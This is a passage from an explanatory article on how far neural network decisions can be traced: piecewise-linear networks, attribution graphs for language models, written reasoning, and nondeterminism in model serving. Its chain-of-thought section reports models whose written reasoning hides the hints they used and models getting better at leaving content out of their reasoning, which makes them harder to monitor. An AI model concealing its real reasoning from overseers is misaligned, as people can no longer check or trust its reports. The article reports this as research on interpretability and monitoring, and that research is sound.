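The "surprisingly few" patterns can still be very numerous. With 1,000 neurons and 20 inputs, *N*^*n*/*n*! has 42 digits. That is far smaller than 2^1000, which has 302 digits, but still means many more regions than there are people. The formula also gives no reduction if a network has fewer neurons than inputs. A digit network with 60 neurons and 784 input pixels could have all 2^60 patterns, and the count is low only because a flat cross-section contains so few of them.

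### How far one person's formula reaches

To explain a single score, the computer runs the network once, records the activation pattern and multiplies out the weights, without having to count the branches. Stargalla and colleagues show that this is fast for any pattern, however many layers the network has.

The result can be short enough to put in a letter. Monke and colleagues multiply each input by its weight in the person's formula and call the product that input's contribution. Ben's income contributes 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900 points and his repayments contribute −3,150. Adding the constant of 600 gives a total of −650. The calculation is exact and shows that his repayments outweighed his income.

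Ben might then want to know how far he has to reduce his repayments. His formula gives a score just above zero at €555 a month, but the network would still refuse him. His first neuron switches off at €600, so his formula no longer applies at €555. His second neuron switches on below €500, which gives him Ana's pattern, and under her formula he needs repayments below €400. If he relied on his own formula, he could pay off some of his debts and then get a second refusal.

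Contributions have a similar weakness. Ana's income contributes 2,250 points to her score of 450. With no income, she would score −2,400 rather than the −1,800 that subtracting this contribution gives, because she would move into another region. The formula is not a sufficient reason either, since a sufficient reason must hold in every region the remaining inputs could lead to.

Despite this, Monke and colleagues treat their contributions as the ground truth and find that popular methods, including some based on Shapley values, give very different figures. Part of the disagreement is a matter of definition, because several of these methods compare a person with an average rather than with zero. But they also applied each popular method to both a network and its tree and often got different results, which is harder to justify because the two have the same outputs. For one method on the iris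 data, the typical difference was more than twice the average size of the figures.

To find out what Ben would really have to change, a computer must look beyond his region. Lim and colleagues describe a search that starts from a person's data and repeatedly examines the nearest unexplored region. It stops when no remaining region could contain a smaller change that flips the output than the best one found so far. The calculation within each region is easy because the formula there is linear, but the search may have to visit a huge number of regions. To reduce that number, Lim and colleagues go through the network layer by layer, which lets them rule out a large region without examining all the smaller ones inside it.

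Ana's formula also applies to anyone who shares her pattern. Hanin and Rolnick prove that each pattern's region is convex, so if two applicants share a pattern, anyone whose data lie on the straight line between theirs shares it too. But in a network with more regions than applicants, many applicants may be the only one in their region.

### Curves and products

The conversion is exact only if each neuron's response consists of straight pieces. Some networks use smooth curves instead, such as the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. An engineer can approximate a curve with short straight lines, but each extra line adds a branch to that neuron's test. With ten lines per neuron, the three-neuron network would have up to 1,000 leaves instead of eight. A curve at the end of the network needs no approximation, because the computer can apply it to the finished score.

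Exact conversion also works for some more complicated networks. Monke and colleagues show how to convert convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, though their software does not yet handle either kind. The tree for a recurrent network needs a separate test for each neuron at every step, so it soon becomes very deep.

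Multiplication is a more serious obstacle. Villani and McBurney examine networks that multiply the outputs of two layers, as in the LSTM, a design for processing sequences. If one neuron outputs income − 1,000 and another outputs repayments + 200, their product contains the term income × repayments. The effect of an extra euro of income then depends on the person's repayments, even if no neuron switches on or off. An exact formula still exists, but it doesn't have a single fixed weight for each input, and each further multiplication can make it more complicated. Language models also multiply internal quantities in layer after layer, so knowing which neurons were on is not enough to give a simple formula for one of their answers.

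## One answer from a language model: attribution graphs

The multiplications inside a language model are less of an obstacle if we want to explain only one answer. On a given prompt, every multiplier has a definite value, so researchers can hold it fixed and treat what remains as a series of sums. Circuit tracing, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, uses this to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and tests it on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

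### How a transformer produces the next word

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer adds to the numbers in each list. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, in amounts that depend on the text. Blocks of neurons then process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token that could come next. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

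An engineer who has the model can record every number in these runs, just as with a smaller network. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, and looking at one neuron at a time doesn't help much, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose two neurons have to represent dogs, taxes and violins. Neuron 1 alone could stand for dogs, neuron 2 alone for taxes, and both together for violins. Someone studying neuron 1 would find that it responds to dogs and violins, which have nothing in common. A text about dogs and taxes would activate both neurons, just as a text about violins does, but such texts are rare, so the ambiguity causes few errors.

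In this example, violins correspond to a combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for internal features, which are particular combinations of values across many neurons, also called directions in the network's activity.

### A stand-in with readable parts

To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a replacement model, a more readable stand-in that imitates the neurons. It keeps the original's attention heads but has millions of features in place of the neurons. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones, a design called a cross-layer transcoder. If *a*^ℓ′ lists how active the features at layer ℓ′ are, the stand-in's version of the neurons' output at layer ℓ is

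$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where the *W*s contain parameters set in training. The training procedure reduces the gap between this sum and what the real neurons produced. It also penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest stand-in for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and on average about 88 of them were active at each token. For Haiku the figures were 30 million and 235.

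Because each feature is rarely active, researchers can try to label it by looking for a common theme in the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely.

When Ameisen and colleagues ran the stand-in on its own, its most likely next token matched that of the 18-layer model on only 50% of prompts. They had left out easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Agreement can be much higher on narrow material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only on the study's own prompts.

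A stand-in can't explain the original model's answer if it gives a different one, so Ameisen and colleagues patch it for each prompt. They run the original model and record how much each attention head copied from each token. They also record the difference, at every layer and token, between the real neurons' output and the stand-in's. They then hold attention and some scaling factors at their recorded values, and add the differences back in as constants called error nodes. The patched stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt.

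This match is less impressive than it sounds because the error nodes absorb whatever the features fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation is exact at that point and gets worse farther away.

### Tracing an acronym

Holding attention fixed makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate, much as a fixed activation pattern turned Ben's network into a single linear formula. If feature *s* has activity *a*ₛ, its contribution to a later feature *t* is

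$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where *w* is the weight of the connection on this prompt. These contributions are the edges of the graph. A feature with activity 2 and a connection weight of 1.5 contributes 3. If two other features contribute 1 and −0.5, the total input to *t* is 3.5, and *t* is active if that exceeds its threshold. The graph also has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs.

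The main example in "Circuit Tracing" is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could hardly have memorised its acronym. Simplified, the graph looks like this:

```
"Digital"    ->  D in the right place  ->
"Analytics"  ->  A in the right place  ->  say "DAG"  ->  output: DAG
"Group"      ->  G in the right place  ->
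```

Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the correct position, and these activate features for the whole string. Each group also has a more direct effect on the output. Other features respond to the text being inside an acronym, or to the N already in the prompt, and they also make "DAG" more likely.

Each entry in the diagram stands for several features, which the researchers grouped by hand. Three features were active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so it makes sense to treat the three as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed, so the diagram's readability depends partly on people deciding which differences to ignore.

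### From millions of edges to a few dozen nodes

A complete graph can have millions of edges even if the prompt is short, because about a hundred features are active at every token and most of them are connected. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. To measure influence, they ignore the signs of the edges and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If the matrix *A* contains the scaled edges, *A*² contains the influence along paths of two edges, *A*³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

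$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Two scores, both defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), measure how much of the computation a graph captures. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from sources other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter, because it is the share of the influence from prompt to output that flows along paths with no error nodes.

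For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the same graph to four sizes and counted whatever they had removed as error:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A patient reader could go through a graph of 27 nodes, but it leaves 42% of the weighted input unexplained. Using 236 nodes reduces that to 13%, for a graph that explains a few letters. The problem is worse for longer prompts, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that labelling and grouping all the nodes of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

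### Changing a feature in the real model

The graph describes the patched stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the activity of some features, feeding the result into the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. In the acronym example, they reversed the activity of each group in turn. Suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for the letters "DA", which matched the graph.

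Lindsey and colleagues tested a graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". If the Texas step matters, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found using a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

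Such a result is hard to explain if the Texas features exist only in the stand-in. Other tests gave odder results. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. They warn readers not to make too much of such patterns.

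They also tested the graphs more systematically, by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The rank correlation across pairs of features was 0.72, so the graph is usually a good guide to which connections matter most. One layer after a change, the effects in the stand-in and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they point in exactly the same direction). The discrepancies grew with each further layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction, and the predictions were much worse many layers later. The researchers suspect that this is partly because they held the scaling factors fixed.

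The published tests are also fairly lenient. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where the change had the greatest effect. A successful test shows that a group of features matters in roughly the way the graph suggests, but it doesn't confirm each edge.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say they found only a small part of what the model did. This is a good success rate for a research tool, since a researcher can move on to another prompt. Someone like Ben, who wants an explanation of one decision, would probably be disappointed.

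### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

A successful graph for one person may not help to explain the next person's result. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts.

This is direct evidence that the same output can depend on different internal parts, much as two patients in the heart-disease forest got the same result without sharing a leaf. Unlike the forest's leaves, however, these features belong to the stand-in rather than the original model, and larger stand-ins had less general features. With more features, training can divide one broad concept into many narrow ones, so the original model's computations on the twelve prompts may overlap more than the features do. Researchers can regroup the narrow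 features by hand, but then the similarity between two paths depends on how they group them.

Some paths have reusable parts. The swap from Texas to California worked because the features for capitals play the same role in both prompts. Arithmetic is even more regular. Ameisen and colleagues examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which feed into features for results ending in 5. Someone who had traced how the model adds 36 + 59 would already understand much of how it adds 46 + 29.

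Outside such narrow tasks, the researchers had little success finding connections that hold for every prompt. The stand-in has a weight between almost any two features, even if they are never active together. A list of the strongest weights into a feature for naming games was therefore full of irrelevant entries. Accounting for how often features are active together removes many of these entries, but can also hide cases in which one feature keeps another inactive.

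### What the graph leaves out

Holding attention fixed makes the calculation possible but removes part of the explanation. In the acronym example, the graph shows almost no influence from the word "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the attention heads copied from, which is fixed in the graph.

For some prompts, the graph leaves out the part that matters. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads copied that word instead of another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model picked 1945. If a lender asked a language model to choose between "A: approve" and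 "B: refuse", Ben might get an equally useless graph.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a remedy. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and copies most from those with the highest scores. The score depends on the numbers at the current token and at the earlier one. If we write each list of numbers as a sum of features, with activities *a*ᵢ at the current token and *b*ⱼ at the earlier one, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

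$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \bigl(v_i^{\top} W v_j\bigr) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here the *v*s are the directions of the features, and *W* contains the head's parameters. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention to a token. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, to find out which heads to examine.

For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found that the important heads respond to features that mark an answer as correct. When they weakened those features on 1945 and strengthened them on another year, Haiku's answer changed to that year. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads responded to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the heads' calculations, Haiku suggested common names for aunts instead.

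A token receives more attention only if others receive less, but the remedy cannot automatically find the features that made a head attend less to the other tokens. It also uses features of a different kind, whose effects on one another through the neurons are no longer simple sums, so some edges are valid only for inputs very close to the prompt being studied.

Error nodes can hide even more. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The stand-in had seen little text of this kind in training. The reduced forest was likewise least reliable for applicants with unusual data, and an investigator may be most interested in such unusual cases.

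Features that stay inactive don't appear in the graph. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answered a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know that those default features were switched off. Lindsey and colleagues discovered this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". That works if someone has already guessed what to compare, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

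Even a graph without any of these gaps would not be a sufficient reason. It covers only one prompt, with attention held fixed as it was there. If we change a single word, attention may change too, and the graph does not guarantee that the output will stay the same.

### Shortcuts in the stand-in

Some researchers raise the more basic objection that the stand-in may reach the same result as the original model in a different way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this on a small logical model whose workings are known. The stand-in turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. Its outputs were right, but its graph left out the intermediate steps.

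The training penalty helps explain why. It limits the total activity of the features, and it depends on the combined length of all the signals a feature sends to later layers. If one feature sends equally strong signals to four layers, their combined length is √4 = 2 times that of one signal, whereas four separate features sending one signal each would count four times. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature supplies the final result directly than when a series of features works it out layer by layer.

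In the Dallas example, such a shortcut would connect Dallas straight to Austin and leave out Texas. The graph would suggest that the model had memorised the answer, when it had actually worked it out in two steps. The swap to California rules this out for that prompt, but researchers could make the swap only because the graph included the Texas features. They can't test a step that the graph omits.

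The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models. Using stand-ins whose features each affect only one layer sometimes led to a very different explanation of the same behaviour, but that doesn't establish which explanation is right.

Ameisen and colleagues had already described a milder version of the problem. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, a stand-in with single-layer features had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, some of which seemed to reinforce features for Denmark and be reinforced by them in turn. The cross-layer version merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which hides any such exchange. Merging can therefore make the graphs less accurate, but it is also the main advantage of the cross-layer version because it makes them readable. On that prompt, it cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

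Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed a possible fix in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), before the ICML paper appeared. Olah trained a stand-in to imitate a network that calculates absolute values. When the training data repeated one example many times, the stand-in learned a special feature for that example, although the network treated it like any other. Olah then penalized the stand-in for responding differently from the network to small changes in the input, and the special feature disappeared. This is encouraging, but Olah presents the work as preliminary, and the network had only one layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would prevent shortcuts across several layers.

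*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can never prove that the stand-in uses the original model's mechanism, since two different mechanisms may produce the same outputs on every test. It compares the stand-in to a laboratory animal that biologists study in place of another species. The objection is weaker against the California swap, because the researchers observed that effect in the original model.

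Another way to avoid the problem is to trace the model's own neurons. A graph that includes every neuron leaves nothing to error nodes, so its replacement score is 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features in stand-ins are "neurons in disguise". It also finds that when only 10 to 100 units may be active at a time, some stand-ins score no better than the neurons. In the experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, however, neurons did much worse than features. Tracing neurons removes the risk that a stand-in works differently from the model, but many neurons respond to unrelated things, so someone has to work out what each one was doing on the prompt at hand.

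### Labels written by a language model

Hours of manual work per graph would rule out routine use, so several groups have tried to automate the labelling with language models. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates, for each neuron, which words of the prompt activated it and which outputs it made more or less likely. The system groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model describes each group. To score a description, another model uses it to predict the group's profile.

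On the Dallas prompt and others like it, Arora and colleagues compared these automatic descriptions with human ones. Predictions of what activates a group had an average correlation with the true values of 0.77 when based on the automatic descriptions and 0.78 when based on the human ones. For a group's effects on the output, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. The system also found groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and changing their activity affected the model's answers.

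Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model describes each feature from passages that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. In a test on 100 prompts that require an intermediate step, as in the Dallas example, the method found a group for that step in 97. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the method had not grouped them. Labeling cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585, far less than an hour of a researcher's time.

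The prompts were easy in that everybody knows which step to expect. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had found by hand. Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had a language model pick ten for review, two of which they judged interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

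A plausible label can also be wrong, which could lead an auditor to blame a feature that had nothing to do with the decision. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to texts about green and promote words for green, so almost anyone would give them the same label. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other, which concerns the numerical codes for green in web design, had no effect. In a test on ten sets of such lookalikes, a language model ranked the features by how likely each was to change the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activate each feature. Further information, including which later features each one influences, improved the score to 0.355, which is still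 poor.

### Written reasoning as a record of the path

Each attribution graph explains one token, so a long answer would need hundreds. Many models already write out intermediate steps before answering, and this text, known as a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. A bank could store this text at almost no cost, and its customers could read it.

The text a model writes is also part of its computation. Each token becomes input for the next, so a figure it calculates in one line can affect the answer ten lines later. This makes written reasoning better evidence than an explanation composed after the answer. But the model can also use information it never writes down. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to use hints hidden in multiple-choice questions. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without.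 Its written reasoning never mentioned a hint and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer. The experiment shows that convincing reasoning can be false, but not how often that happens in ordinary use, because they trained the model to behave this way.

One way to check a model's written reasoning is to compare it with what happened inside the model. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider that tracing a whole chain of thought takes too much computation. Instead, they select a few tokens in each sentence that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. They build small attribution graphs for these tokens and measure how much the structure of the graphs differs from that of the written steps. On four datasets, this detected misleading reasoning better than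 earlier methods. However, the method shares the weaknesses of the stand-in, so a mismatch could also mean that the graphs are wrong.

Written reasoning may also leave out more as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. A loan decision needs far less calculation, so such a model could presumably make one without writing down any steps.

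AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The tests used explicit instructions and did not measure how often models omit things without being told to. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, an OpenAI study similarly notes that a model's ability to control its written reasoning does not prove that it deceives anyone.

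Some of the change comes from engineering decisions. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' design so they can compute for longer before each token of written reasoning. This seems to make them more capable, but it may leave less of the work in the text. Cost matters too. Инк reports that OpenAI found a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computing power, so a company answering millions of requests would have to pay extra for more readable reasoning.

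## A served model: why the same request may not run the same way twice

Attribution graphs and written reasoning both describe a single run of a model, and a second run on the same prompt may produce a different answer. The law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that the outputs of language models are probabilistic and "therefore defy step by step tracing".

An engineer can record a run as it happens, even if nobody could ever repeat it. Replaying the run is harder because serving software usually picks words at random on purpose, and the arithmetic can also come out slightly differently from one run to the next.

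### Random on purpose

To pick each token, the software turns the model's scores into probabilities and makes a random draw. If token *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a lender's model is about to write its decision on Ben, and gives "approve" a score of 2 and "refuse" a score of 1. If we ignore all other tokens, "approve" has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

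The draw is easy to repeat. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. At a temperature of 1, Ben gets a refusal if the formula produces 0.81, because 0.81 is above 0.73. Anyone with the seed can produce 0.81 again. Users of two popular open-source serving programs can set a seed for each request, as vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explain.

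This may not reassure Ben, because the random draw helped determine his result. No set of facts about him is enough to explain the refusal, since a different seed would have led to an approval. A lender can avoid this dependence on the draw by setting the temperature to zero.

### Three numbers and two sums

At temperature zero every run should be the same, but in practice the answers can still differ. The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

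```
(1000 + 4) + 4:   1004 rounds to 1000,  then 1004 rounds to 1000 again
1000 + (4 + 4):   4 + 4 = 8,            then 1008 rounds to 1010
```

Real models keep more digits than this in many of their sums, but they add thousands of numbers at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, includes an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in different orders gave 102 different results.

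The routines that language models use on graphics chips normally add in a fixed order, even though the chips' processors work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable sequence. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical every time. Many programmers blamed the parallel processors for changes in the order, and Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, admits to having believed this. The number of requests the server is handling can change the order.

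### How other users change the sum

Graphics chips are most efficient when they do many similar calculations at once, so a server groups requests from different users into a batch. After each new token, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join. The batch might hold three requests at one moment and forty a second later.

The fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a chip that has two processors and has to add up rows of four numbers. If there is only one row, each processor adds two of its numbers, and the chip then combines the two results. If there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. With three-digit arithmetic and the row 1000, 4, 4, 4, this gives:

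```
one row:    (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4)   ->  1000 + 8  ->  1010
four rows:  ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4   ->  1000
```

Only the number of other rows matters here, not their contents. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server as a whole is deterministic, since an identical set of requests would get identical answers. But Ben can't control how many other people are using the server, so the result looks random to him.

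Most of these differences are too small to affect the text, but they can matter when two tokens have almost the same score. If "approve" has a score of 14.001 and "refuse" has 14.000, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The chosen token becomes part of the input for choosing the next one, so a single changed word can lead to a completely different answer.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

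Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

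Both are true, so this first difference was harmless. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured how such differences affect whether answers are correct. It tested three models at temperature zero on school mathematics problems, changing only whether the server reused stored calculations when several prompts began with the same text, which can also alter the order of additions. Reuse changed the text of 34% to 47% of the answers. Average accuracy hardly changed, but between 1% and 2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right.

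A bank that checks only its average error rate would see nothing unusual in such figures, even if some applicants' approvals had turned into refusals.

Batch size does not always affect answers as much as it did with the Feynman prompt. In one of Verma's tests, a smaller Qwen model gave a different answer in a batch of eight identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128. When Verma repeated the test five times, the differences disappeared. The 80 answers are therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

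### What identical answers cost

The remedy is to use routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The routines are slower because they can't use the best method for each batch size. For 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab measured 26 seconds with the standard routines, 55 with its first version of the new ones and 42 with an improved version.

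Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average of 34% for SGLang's version. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites tests in which that mode reduced tokens per second from Llama 3 models by up to 52%, and Zhao and colleagues measured reductions of up to 74% with such routines. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its own routines add very little overhead. The slowdown seems to depend heavily on how much engineering a company puts in.

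Zhao and colleagues found a faster method, which keeps the fast routines but always gives them a batch of the same size when generating text, filling empty places with dummy entries. It processes each new prompt separately. One step of text generation for 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for the order-preserving routines and 19.4 for the standard ones.

As of late 2026, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are off by default, and vLLM's is still in beta. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both modes by varying the batch size, how the server split up prompts and its use of stored calculations, then comparing the model's complete list of token scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. SGLang's passed with one attention routine, but with another the scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons of one kind.

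With Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons in every category. The test is a little unfair to vLLM, because its list of tested models doesn't include Gemma 3. Different scores also don't always lead to different text. Still, an operator who turns on a deterministic mode should test it on the model they serve. Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the standard modes.

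An operator can make a language model repeatable, though doing so has drawbacks. A customer who sends prompts to someone else's server usually can't, so for that customer the common claim is nearly true.

### Six experts out of 256

In the networks described so far, every input goes through the same set of parameters, even if many neurons are off. Many large models now use a design called a mixture of experts, in which different inputs run different parts of the network. Each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, known as experts, and a small component called the router gives each one a score for the current token. The computer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

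$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x).$$

Here *S* is the set of chosen experts, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is a weight based on its score. Expert routing resembles the branches in the loan program, which skipped line 6 for Ana and line 5 for Ben.

There are far more possible routes, though. If a router picks 8 of 256 experts, one layer allows

$$\binom{256}{8} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

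different selections. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model released in 2026, picks 6 of 256, which allows about 3.7 × 10¹¹. It has 43 layers, and the first three assign experts by a fixed rule. The other 40 could in principle combine their selections in a number of ways that has 463 digits, for a single token. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and picks 6 of 384 experts in each, or about 4.3 × 10¹² possible selections per layer. This design saves a great deal of computation, since the Flash version has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token.

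A record of the route is small. For V4-Flash, it would hold 43 × 6 = 258 expert numbers per token, or about 77 kilobytes for a 300-token answer, plus a similar amount per token for the prompt. But Ben would learn little from reading that expert 112 ran in layer 17, because each expert has about 25 million parameters and the record does not show what any of them contributed.

### When rounding changes the route

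Rounding can change the selection if the last expert chosen and the first one left out have almost the same score. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B, then ran the same text through the model again in a different program. About 10% of the routers' selections differed between the two runs, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

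That comparison was between a program for generating text and one for training, so two batches on the same server may differ less. Verma's tests of batch size did not record the routes. They do suggest that models with experts vary at least as much as those without, although the models also differed in other ways.

*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) isolated the effect of rounding by changing only how DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds up the outputs of its six experts, which can be added in 720 orders. One experiment used a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday" and changed the order in a single layer. Under one rounding scheme, the 720 orders reduced to 360 distinct cases, of which 202 led to text about layoffs, 113 to hiring and 45 to something else.

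This result came from a controlled test with rounding that differed from the software's usual method. When Zhu used a scheme that matched the usual method, changing the order affected neither the routes nor the text in any of 192 runs. Under the three other schemes, the routes changed in every run. The experiment shows that rounding alone can change both the route and the meaning of an answer, but it did not measure how often this happens on a real server.

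Other users can also affect the route more directly. *DiFR* (2025) notes that some systems limit how many tokens an expert can process at once. If too many tokens in the batch are routed to the same expert, some of them may not be processed by it. The route one request takes can then depend on the content of other people's requests as well as their number.

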